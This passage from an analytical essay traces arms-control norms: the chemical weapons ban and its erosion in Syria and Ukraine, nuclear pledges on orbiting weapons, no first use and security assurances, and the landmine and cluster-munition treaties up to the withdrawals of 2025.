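Iraq had belonged to the Geneva Protocol since 1931. From 1983 it attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas and later nerve agents, and in March 1988 its gas attack on Halabja killed thousands of Kurdish civilians. The UN Security Council condemned the use of gas but imposed no sanctions for it. Iraq denied using chemical weapons until the last year of the war, when its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told foreign critics that they lived on "a civilized continent" and saw such matters differently. Price and Tannenwald point out that even then Iraq said it supported the general ban and, unlike German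 officials and Senator Reed, did not claim that gas was humane.

The war showed that the Protocol did little to protect a country without gas of its own. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris, reaffirmed the Protocol and called for a complete ban. Negotiators had been working on one for years, partly because members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. Inspections were the main obstacle until Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them in 1987. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. Chemical companies, some of which had lobbied against the Protocol in the 1920s, now helped to design inspections they could accept.

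Governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris on 13 January 1993, and it came into force on 29 April 1997. It prohibits making, storing and transferring chemical weapons as well as using them, and allows no reservations to its articles. A new member must declare its weapons and production plants within 30 days. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, then check the declaration, watch the destruction and make routine visits to civilian chemical plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, which the suspect has no right to refuse. No member used this power in the Convention's first 25 years.

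By 2022 the Convention had 193 members, with 98% of the world's population (InDepthNews, *All stakeholders have a role to play*). Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. Members declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons (WFUNA, *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide*, 2025), most of which belonged to Russia and the United States.

States with declared chemical weapons were supposed to destroy them by 2007, or by 2012 with an extension. Russia and the United States missed both dates. Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW at the time, recalls that there was no legal basis for a further extension, so after fierce debate the members let the owners continue destroying their stockpiles in exchange for more transparency. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) says this completed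 the destruction of all declared stockpiles.

This is a much larger change in behaviour than human rights treaties have produced, but the selection problem applies here too. The US Congress ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of its ageing stockpile, eight years before the Convention opened for signature. Both superpowers also had nuclear weapons, so they needed gas less than a weaker state might. The Convention probably did more to make the destruction complete, verifiable and hard to reverse than to persuade the states with the largest stockpiles to begin it.

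A verified ban was signed 94 years after the Hague declaration and came into force four years later. The last declared stocks were destroyed 124 years after the declaration. This outcome depended on events that a campaigner in 1899 could not have planned. Gas had to become notorious through mass use, and governments had to reuse a broken ban as a precedent. Iraq's use of gas then showed that a promise without inspectors could not protect a poorly armed victim. Finally, the end of the Cold War made the two countries with the largest stocks willing to let foreign inspectors into their depots.

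### Syria's hidden arsenal

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). The United States threatened air strikes. President Bashar al-Assad's government, an ally of Russia, joined the Convention within weeks under an American–Russian deal, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price, 2013) argued that the attack was reinforcing the norm, because governments and the public were outraged and both sides in the war denied using gas.

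Price was right about the reaction, but the reaction did not stop the attacks. Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that Assad kept using chemical weapons after inspectors had verified the destruction of his declared stockpile. In 2018 the OPCW's members gave its staff the power to identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes the staff's latest finding, on the seventh incident they have investigated. They found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on caves at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

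Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors search more freely. In May 2026 they reported dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the bombs matched those used in two attacks in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. ThePrint reported that inspectors had since verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. In November the government destroyed the first of its chemical missiles under OPCW supervision, according to Shatta (2026) of Syria's state news agency.

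By March 2026 the OPCW had resolved only 7 of the 26 problems it had identified in Syria's declarations since 2014, and more than 100 sites may still need a visit. At one base near Aleppo, inspectors who came to examine 75 suspicious cylinders learned that someone had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier.

Syria showed the limits of verification. Inspectors can confirm that a government has destroyed the weapons it declared, and they noticed early on that Assad's declarations were inconsistent. But they could not find the undeclared weapons while he controlled the country.

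### Tear gas in Ukraine

The most frequent recent allegations concern CS, a tear gas that police may use on crowds but that the Convention prohibits as a method of warfare. Soldiers can use it to drive an enemy out of a trench and into gunfire. Between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW published three reports confirming CS in samples from Ukraine's front line. The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples* reports that the third covered seven samples, including grenade shells, soil and the remains of a drone.

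None of the reports identified who had used it. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes the organisation's explanation that its mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from". The OPCW's power to name perpetrators covers only Syria, and its members would have to vote to extend it to another country.

Other evidence points mainly to Russia. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Reports Over 13,300 Russian Chemical Attacks Since 2022* notes that Dutch intelligence called Russian use "large-scale and systematic" in July 2025. The United States had accused Russia in May 2024 of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, though the OPCW said that month that neither side had sufficiently substantiated its claims. Ukraine (2025) told the OPCW that 2,591 of its servicemen had sought medical care for symptoms of chemical exposure. By November 2026,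 Ukraine claimed to have documented more than 14,000 cases, according to the news agency UNN. These totals come from a country at war, so they are less reliable than the laboratory findings.

That month Ukraine also gave the OPCW's members a 79-page report blaming Russian troops for a CS attack in September 2024. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the report, while Russia's envoy said it relied on a fabricated social media post. Russia has also accused Ukrainian forces of using chloropicrin in January and April 2026, according to Aleshin (2026), writing for a Russian state news site.

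### Is the norm eroding?

The ban has lost little formal support. Nearly every state still belongs to the Convention, and governments accused of using chemical weapons deny it. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price argued that such denials help the norm because they present gas as aberrant even while an army is using it. This argument has some merit, but it makes the claim that the norm is strong very hard to disprove, since only an open defence of gas would count as weakness if compliance and denied violations both count as strength.

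States' behaviour is more worrying. Syria used lethal gas for years after joining the Convention. If the allegations against Russia are correct, a permanent member of the Security Council now routinely uses the tear gas CS in war. This resembles the norm erosion that Fazal and Gunitsky describe, in which states challenge a rule at its edges. CS suits such a challenge because it rarely kills and police can legally use it. Assassins have also used more lethal substances. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog.

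Enforcement is uneven. Russia has failed three times in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*, and the EU has sanctioned Russian military units linked to chemical weapons. But the OPCW's director-general said in March 2026 that its staff could not investigate allegations in Sudan's civil war on their own initiative. Koblentz warns that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, just as inspectors have gained access to Syria's hidden sites.

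On balance, the norm is eroding in practice, mostly through weak enforcement and the use of tear gas, while the rule against lethal gas in battle still has broad support. The erosion would be much more serious if a government openly defended gas as a legitimate weapon, as Germany did in 1915. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has done so.

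## Nuclear pledges: weapons in orbit, no first use and security assurances

Governments have made promises about nuclear weapons that resemble the early promises about gas. Some have said they will never use nuclear weapons first, and others that they will not use them against countries that have none. A government can make either promise without dismantling any warheads. The pledge not to put nuclear weapons in orbit became the most fully binding. The United States and the Soviet Union backed it in a UN resolution in 1963, when neither had any nuclear weapons in orbit, and accepted it as treaty law in 1967.

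### Why neither side wanted bombs in orbit

In the late 1950s, some American air force generals wanted satellites that could drop nuclear bombs. According to *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono 2025), the idea lost support because missiles on the ground were cheaper, more accurate and quicker to use. In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States had no programme to put such weapons in orbit and said that doing so was "just not a rational military strategy".

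American officials also wanted the Soviet government to tolerate spy satellites, and a ban on bombs in orbit would help them argue that a satellite carrying a camera was peaceful even if the military ran it. Both governments feared an expensive race between orbiting weapons and weapons to destroy them. They also knew that satellites were fragile. In July 1962 the United States had exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. It damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025).

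Schelling was less enthusiastic about a ban. He thought people were rejecting bomb-carrying satellites without considering them on their merits, and that such weapons might make a surprise attack less tempting.

The main obstacle was inspection. The United States usually insisted on it in arms control, but officials feared that foreign inspectors near American rockets would learn about its secret spy satellites. Kennedy's advisers at first unanimously opposed a ban. Porteous recounts that Kennedy asked them in July 1962 whether they had to demand inspection on every subject. By October he had approved a ban by declaration only. Soviet diplomats replied that the United States would also have to remove its military bases from Europe and Asia.

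The Soviets became more flexible after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told the State Department official Raymond Garthoff that his government was wary of inspections. Garthoff answered that the United States would not insist on them, and Gromyko soon publicly proposed a ban on weapons in orbit.

On 17 October 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1884, *Question of general and complete disarmament*, by acclamation. The resolution, which was not legally binding, welcomed the stated intention of the United States and the Soviet Union not to station weapons of mass destruction in space, and called on all states to refrain from doing so. Kennedy preferred a resolution to a formal agreement because it would avoid problems in Congress, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the decision.

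According to the same record, officials disagreed over the wording. Some, apparently in the Defense Department, wanted to leave room for nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapons in orbit, although one of them, Paul Nitze, admitted that nobody had a clear idea why. Secretary of State Dean Rusk insisted that the ban cover all nuclear weapons. The exception he rejected would have allowed the kind of weapon that the United States now accuses Russia of developing.

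### What the Outer Space Treaty added

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Outer Space Treaty on 27 January 1967, and the US Senate approved it 88 to 0. Article IV made the resolution's request legally binding, in almost the same words. The treaty also banned military bases and weapons tests on the Moon.

The Outer Space Treaty lets members visit one another's facilities on the Moon but gives them no right to inspect spacecraft in Earth orbit. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* reports that American negotiators had orders to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 1966 that the United States could not tell whether a satellite carried a nuclear weapon. President Johnson's officials thought this was tolerable because a single weapon in orbit would not upset the military balance, and a force large enough to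 do so would be very hard to hide.

The Soviet Union soon tested the limits of the ban by developing a missile that would put a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit of the Earth. The warhead could approach the United States from the south and avoid the main warning radars. Buono notes that the Soviet military tested the system two days before its government signed the treaty.

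When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced the tests in November 1967, he said they had not violated the treaty. The missiles had carried no warheads and had not completed an orbit, and the treaty did not prohibit developing a weapon. Some members of Congress and State Department officials disagreed. But the administration wanted Soviet help to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so it had a reason to be lenient. The Soviet Union later abandoned the system without putting a warhead in orbit.

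Historians disagree about what the Outer Space Treaty achieved. Hal Brands thinks it helped make more ambitious arms agreements possible. Walter McDougall called it "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space free of weapons, and many scholars think governments would never have signed it if such weapons had been practical at the time. The sceptics better explain why the pledge became law so quickly. It did so within four years because neither power had to give up anything it wanted in 1963 or 1967. For the same reason, decades of compliance are weak evidence that the treaty could restrain a government that wanted a nuclear weapon in orbit.

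### The claims about a Russian weapon

Russia may now be such a government. In 2024 American officials said it was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which President Putin denied. That April Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed Article IV. On 23 November 2026, German media reported that Western intelligence services believed Russia was preparing to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, before the end of the year. German officials would not confirm the report (Cook, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*, 2026). The satellite is thought to be an operational version of Kosmos-2553, an earlier Russian spacecraft (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space*, 2026).

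Russia regards destroying American satellites as part of its plans for nuclear war, according to *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026). This differs from the reasons for putting nuclear weapons in orbit that persuaded nobody in the 1960s. A bomb in orbit would be a very good way to destroy satellites, though a poor way to hit a city. *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) quotes a warning that such a weapon could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of satellites. Because one weapon would be enough, the Johnson administration's argument about verification no longer works.

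Under the earlier signing model, complying with Article IV required the Soviet Union to give up almost nothing in 1967, but it may now require Russia to give up something its military values. The chance of proving a violation has hardly improved. No international agreement sets out a procedure for checking whether a satellite carries a nuclear weapon (Cotterell, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*). In early December, Russia also told the UN that it would stop reporting its military satellites, according to *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites* (Gohd, 2026).

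The Russian embassy in Berlin called the German reports propaganda and said that Russia strictly observes the Outer Space Treaty. Like the governments accused of using gas, Russia denies breaking the rule rather than claiming a right to break it. If it does launch the satellite, other governments may have only their own intelligence to counter its denial.

### Promises not to use nuclear weapons first

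Three governments have made the best-known promises of no first use.

| State | Pledge | Exceptions and later changes |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1964, on the day of its first nuclear test | None stated, and still in force |
| Soviet Union | 1982 | Russia dropped it in 1993 |
| India | 1998, after its second round of tests | Since 2003, has allowed nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack |

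The Soviet no-first-use pledge lasted as long as it suited the country's military position. NATO would not match it, because its members relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first to deter the Warsaw Pact's larger armies. Soviet leaders expected to do better in a war without nuclear weapons, so they gave up little by making the pledge, and it embarrassed NATO. After the Soviet collapse, Russia had weaker conventional forces than NATO, and it left the pledge out of its new military doctrine in November 1993.

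East German military files that became available after reunification cast doubt on the sincerity of the Soviet pledge. Researchers who studied them, including the historian Beatrice Heuser, found that Warsaw Pact exercises into the 1980s had rehearsed heavy nuclear strikes on Western Europe early in a war. The files are good evidence that the pledge did not govern military training, but weaker evidence that Soviet leaders intended to fire first. Some scenarios, including one from a 1979 exercise that the Polish government made public in 2005, assumed that NATO had already used nuclear weapons. In interviews after the Cold War, former Soviet officers said that their commanders understood how devastating a nuclear war would be and badly wanted to avoid one, which, if true, suggests that fear of the consequences restrained them more than the pledge did.

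Analysts have usually judged China's no-first-use pledge by its nuclear deployments. For decades, China had few missiles that could reach the United States, and it stored warheads separately from missiles. Such a force could retaliate after an attack but was badly suited to starting a nuclear war. This made the pledge more believable than words alone, because China had sacrificed the ability to strike quickly.

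That evidence is getting weaker. The US Defense Department estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and China has built about 300 new missile silos. American officials also think it is preparing to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. A larger force on higher alert does not break a no-first-use pledge, and China may be building one because it fears that the United States could destroy a small force. But outsiders can no longer assume that China would be unable to strike first. Perry World House (2026) notes that a Chinese missile test over the Pacific in July 2026 highlighted uncertainty about why China is expanding its forces.

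India's 2003 exception allows it to use nuclear weapons first against an enemy that has used only chemical or biological weapons. In 2019 its defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that the future of the policy would depend on circumstances. India has not formally withdrawn its no-first-use pledge, but its neighbours now have less reason to rely on it.

### Promises to countries without nuclear weapons

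A state that renounces nuclear weapons wants a promise that others will not use them against it. Diplomats call this a negative security assurance. In 1978 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each gave one at a UN session on disarmament, with different conditions. The American version did not protect a country that joined a nuclear power in attacking the United States or its allies.

Many states wanted a treaty instead. They had some leverage in 1995, when the members of the NPT had to decide how long to extend it. That April the NPT's five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) gave new assurances, and the Security Council took note of them in resolution 984. Only China's assurance had no exceptions. A month later the members extended the NPT indefinitely. The exchange was uneven, because the other members gave up the chance to bargain over the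 treaty's renewal, while the nuclear powers could later revise their declarations. It is hard to know how many governments the assurances won over.

Regional treaties have made some assurances legally binding. All five powers have ratified a protocol that forbids them to use nuclear weapons against members of the 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone. The United States has signed but not ratified similar protocols for Africa, the South Pacific and Central Asia. Governments have therefore been most willing to make the promise binding in regions where they were least likely to want to use nuclear weapons.

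When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, though Russia kept control of the launch systems. On 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine, promising to respect its borders, not to use force against it, and not to use nuclear weapons against it unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear power. The signatories had to consult one another if questions arose about these commitments. American officials insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantee" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine.

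Ukraine sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996. It also received money and reactor fuel, and it might have struggled to maintain or use the weapons, so the memorandum was not its only reason to disarm. But it gave up weapons that it could not easily get back, while the other signatories could at any time break the promises they made in return.

Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders by annexing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but most of the memorandum deals with other commitments. Ukraine could cite the memorandum's clear text, and Western governments also cited it when they imposed sanctions, but it did not oblige them to send troops or weapons. Its failure makes it harder to persuade another country to give up nuclear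 weapons in return for similar promises.

### A sentence that all five powers could accept

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the same five powers affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev had first agreed on in 1985. They also said that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war, according to the text in commonspace.eu's *Nuclear weapons states issue a joint statement*.

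Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. Putin warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never experienced in their history, and within days he put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. He was using nuclear threats to protect an invasion, which is hard to reconcile with a defensive purpose. But Russia could say that it was deterring NATO from joining the war, and the earlier statement was too imprecise to settle whether that made the threats defensive.

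The sentence may still have been useful to others. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, China and India, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons inadmissible. The CIA's director, William Burns, said the following month that warnings from China's and India's leaders were affecting Russia. A statement that Russia had signed made such warnings easier to justify. But nobody outside Putin's circle can say how much the words mattered, because he also had reason to fear a Western military response, and using nuclear weapons might not have helped his army much.

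### Do such words support a taboo?

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Tannenwald argues that a taboo has helped to prevent nuclear use since 1945. In the early 1950s, she writes, American officials resented the idea that nuclear weapons were different and wanted to treat them as ordinary weapons. By the Vietnam War, senior officials found using nuclear weapons almost unthinkable, even though North Vietnam had none to retaliate with. She attributes the change partly to protest movements, UN debates and arms control agreements that set nuclear weapons apart. On this view, a pledge can be useful even if nobody quite believes the government making it, because each repetition makes nuclear use harder to justify.

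Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how strongly Americans hold the taboo against using nuclear weapons in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Participants read about a plan to destroy a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. When nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to succeed, only about a fifth preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success and the conventional one 45%, about half did. The researchers concluded that most people were weighing military results and did not regard nuclear use as forbidden.

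Sagan and Valentino found even less restraint in a 2017 study about a war with Iran. Nearly 60% of Americans approved of a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians if the alternative was an invasion expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers.

These experiments seriously weaken the claim that the American public has internalised the taboo. They are less informative about presidents and generals, who would have to live with the consequences and might face retaliation. Reid Pauly studied American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and experts who played them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran survey in 2020 and found that support fell when people first considered the laws of war. This is some evidence that reminding people of a rule can influence those who would otherwise ignore it.

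The link between pledges and restraint is still mostly a guess. When China made the first lasting promise of no first use, no government had used nuclear weapons in war for nineteen years, so such promises cannot explain the restraint of those years. They might help maintain an existing taboo. But if the public would accept nuclear use when it seemed to save soldiers' lives, a leader who broke a pledge in those circumstances might lose little support at home.

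### After the 2026 review conference

The NPT's 191 members meet about every five years to review it. Their conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure mainly on a dispute about Iran's nuclear programme. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous", according to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

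The drafts show which promises the nuclear powers were willing to repeat. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first draft with the last. The final draft kept the statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and the mention of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. It left out the first draft's reference to no first use, its strongest wording on legally binding security assurances and its passage on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States said it had been ready to accept the final draft.

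The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* quotes the association's director, Daryl Kimball, blaming the five nuclear powers for pressing other states to accept a text without concrete steps. Kimball is not neutral, since he campaigns for disarmament, but the changes between the drafts fit his complaint. The sentence from 2022 probably survived because it required nothing new of anyone.

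The NPT's legal obligations and the existing assurances remain in force, but limits on nuclear arsenals are weaker than when governments gave those assurances. As Perry World House notes, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal. The five powers have at least talked about when they might use nuclear weapons. Documents collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) record a "candid discussion" of their doctrines, chaired by China.

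On 19 November 2026, Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and again declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. According to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they also agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration set no date for the dialogue and did not mention no-first-use pledges or security assurances. The German reports about Sputnik-S appeared four days later.

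Cotterell suggests that the three governments use the dialogue to discuss how to verify that satellites are unarmed. In a joint report that month, three research organisations concluded that such checks would be difficult but feasible, and listed inspections before launch among the options. Each government would have to give up some secrecy to let foreign inspectors examine a military satellite, a greater concession than the declaration requires.

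## Landmines: from export moratoria to a treaty, and the withdrawals of 2025

Anti-personnel landmines, small explosives that go off when a person steps on or near them, were cheap, and most armies owned some. The campaign against them began in 1992 with an easy commitment, a one-year American ban on exports. Five years later, 122 governments signed a treaty that required them to destroy their stocks. This is the clearest norm cascade on record, but five members have since left the treaty so they can use mines again.

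### A ban on selling, but not on using

Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans sponsored the American moratorium, which became law in October 1992. In the previous ten years the State Department had approved only ten commercial export licences for these mines, worth $980,000, and the Pentagon had sold about 109,000 more mines to foreign governments. The army kept its mines and could still lay them. Congress later extended the ban several times. In December 1993 the UN General Assembly asked other states to adopt similar bans, and many did so on terms that suited them.

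| Country | Year | What the moratorium covered | What the country gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1992 | All anti-personnel mines | A small trade |
| France | 1993 | All anti-personnel mines | Almost nothing, since by its own account it had stopped exporting in the 1980s |
| Britain | 1994 | Mines that do not destroy themselves | Sales of older models |
| Italy | 1994 | All anti-personnel mines | An industry that had been among the world's largest exporters |
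| Russia | 1994 | Mines that are undetectable or do not destroy themselves | Sales of older models |
| China | 1996 | Mines that break the revised UN rules of that year | Sales of older models |

Only Italy risked losing much, and its manufacturers were already past their peak. The moratoria were probably more useful as a precedent than as a restriction on trade. Once a government had agreed that mines were too harmful to sell, campaigners could ask why its own soldiers should lay them.

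The United States never joined the treaty that followed, but it kept its export ban for 32 years, until it badly wanted to supply mines to another country. It broke the ban in 2024 by sending mines to Ukraine, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the research project of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

### Did the ban pass a tipping point?

In May 1996, members of a UN convention on conventional weapons tightened its rules on mines but did not ban them. The convention worked by consensus, so any major military power could block a ban. Canada then invited sympathetic governments to a meeting in Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, in October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back to sign a treaty by December 1997.

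| Date | Governments | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | About 40 | Told campaigners they favoured a ban |
| October 1996 | 50 | Signed a declaration in Ottawa in favour of a ban |
| May 1997 | About 60 | Supported a ban, by Finnemore and Sikkink's count |
| June 1997 | 97 | Signed a declaration in Brussels backing a treaty that year |
| December 1997 | 122 | Signed the treaty |
| September 1998 | 40 | Ratified it, enough to bring it into force six months later |

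Almost all of the 124 states that Finnemore and Sikkink say ratified the treaty in December 1997 only signed it then. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) counts 122 signatures on 3 and 4 December and notes that Canada also ratified on the first day.

Support grew by one or two governments a month in the year to May 1997, then by 37 in a few weeks. These figures seem to show a tipping point at about 60 governments, roughly a third of the UN's 185 members at the time, but they come from lists of different things. Nobody could sign the treaty before December, so the 122 signatures include governments that had made up their minds months earlier. The sharpest rise also coincided with the Brussels conference, where governments had a declaration to sign, so a government that decided in March to support a ban might not appear on any list until June.

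Opening a treaty for signature does not by itself attract 122 governments. The UN convention on conventional weapons, open since 1981, still had only about 50 members in 1995. So support for a mine ban did surge, but the dates do not show that it surged because a third of states had already joined.

Other events in 1997 helped the treaty. British and French voters elected new governments in May and June, and both governments soon backed it. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had publicised the issue by visiting minefields in Angola and Bosnia, died the day before the final negotiations opened in Oslo. In October the campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize.

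### Why governments wanted to be early

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Richard Price argued that the campaign succeeded by publicising the injuries mines caused, building networks across borders, and connecting mines to rules that governments already accepted, such as the duty to spare civilians. The campaign also reversed the burden of proof, so that officials had to explain in public why their country needed mines.

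That became harder in 1996, when the Red Cross published a military study of 26 conflicts which found that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome. In the earlier signing model, the study reduced the loss governments expected from giving up mines. Many may have accepted the ban partly because they expected to lose little.

Price emphasises pressure on reluctant governments. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that early supporters of the mine and cluster munitions bans responded more to praise. Campaigners published a list of governments that favoured a mine ban and congratulated each one they added. Governments such as Canada's wanted to be seen as leaders, so they joined before there were many others to imitate. The cascade therefore began earlier than the norm life cycle predicts, and for different reasons.

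This reverses the logic of Granovetter's thresholds at the start of a campaign, because a government that wants credit for leading gains most by joining when few others have. The desire for that credit can keep a campaign growing when a threshold model would predict a stall. The hundredth government to join gets less credit for leading, and presumably joins for the more familiar reasons of conformity and legitimacy.

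Petrova also argues that a norm can spread because great powers oppose it. A middle-sized state cannot easily claim to lead a campaign that the United States is already leading. American, Russian and Chinese opposition left that role open to smaller states and also allowed a stricter text. In Oslo the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay of several years before the main obligations applied. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join the treaty.

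Both of Petrova's cases succeeded, which makes it hard to know how much the great powers' opposition contributed. The great powers also opposed the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, and none of them has joined it. Opposition may help a campaign recruit countries that can do without a weapon, but it does not win over those that feel they need it.

### How Britain changed its mind about cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and then behave like landmines. Norway began negotiations on a ban in 2007, following Canada's approach. Britain at first tried to weaken the ban. Its officials agreed to retire "dumb" cluster munitions but wanted to keep newer ones, including an artillery shell whose M85 bomblets were supposed to destroy themselves.

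Petrova explained what happened next in a 2016 article, *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement*. Britain had said that it opposed weapons that did unacceptable harm to civilians, so campaigners set out to show that the M85 was one. Researchers who examined unexploded bomblets in Lebanon estimated that about 10% had failed, compared with the 1% its supporters claimed. This entrapped British officials, who could no longer defend the M85 on the humanitarian grounds they had chosen themselves. They were also enticed by the credit Britain could expect for helping to lead the ban instead of obstructing it.

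In May 2008, as negotiators met in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions opened for signature that December, and by the end of 2013 Britain had destroyed almost 39 million bomblets. The destruction is strong evidence of changed behaviour, because Britain had used these weapons in Iraq in 2003 and had argued for keeping some of them. Britain got one important concession, a clause that lets members fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions. Without that clause, the ban would have strained its alliance with the United States.

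### Mines made, sold and laid

The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits using, making, storing and transferring anti-personnel mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. They have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Some were old and due for disposal anyway, but armies also gave up mines that were part of their war plans.

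The norm against anti-personnel mines also influenced several states that never joined the treaty. The United States stopped making the mines in 1997 and has hardly used them since the Gulf War of 1991. Open trade almost disappeared, and most of the 50 or so countries that once made mines stopped. The treaty was not the only cause, because the American army had other weapons and the export moratoria came first.

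Countries at war have shown much less restraint. Russia and Myanmar, which are not members of the treaty, have used mines extensively, according to Landmine Monitor. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) also lists Iran and North Korea as users, along with armed groups in at least 13 countries. Thailand has accused Cambodia, a treaty member, of laying new mines along their border, which Cambodia denies.

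Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a British mine-clearing charity. Recorded casualties had fallen to about 3,500 in 2013. The recent increase is weak evidence of the effects of withdrawals from the treaty. Half the casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), according to Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Neither country has joined the treaty, and the number rose in Syria because civilians were returning home after the war. The total also includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs. Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines are a closer measure, and MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025) reports that these tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540.

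### Five withdrawals and a suspension

Lithuania was the first country to leave either the Mine Ban Treaty or the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its parliament voted in July 2024 to withdraw from the latter, and the withdrawal took effect in March 2025. Lithuania said it had never owned cluster munitions, so joining had not required it to give any up. It left once it thought it might want them.

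The same month, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland announced its own plan two weeks later. All five countries border Russia and said that its full-scale invasion of Ukraine had transformed their security (UN News, 2025). The Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

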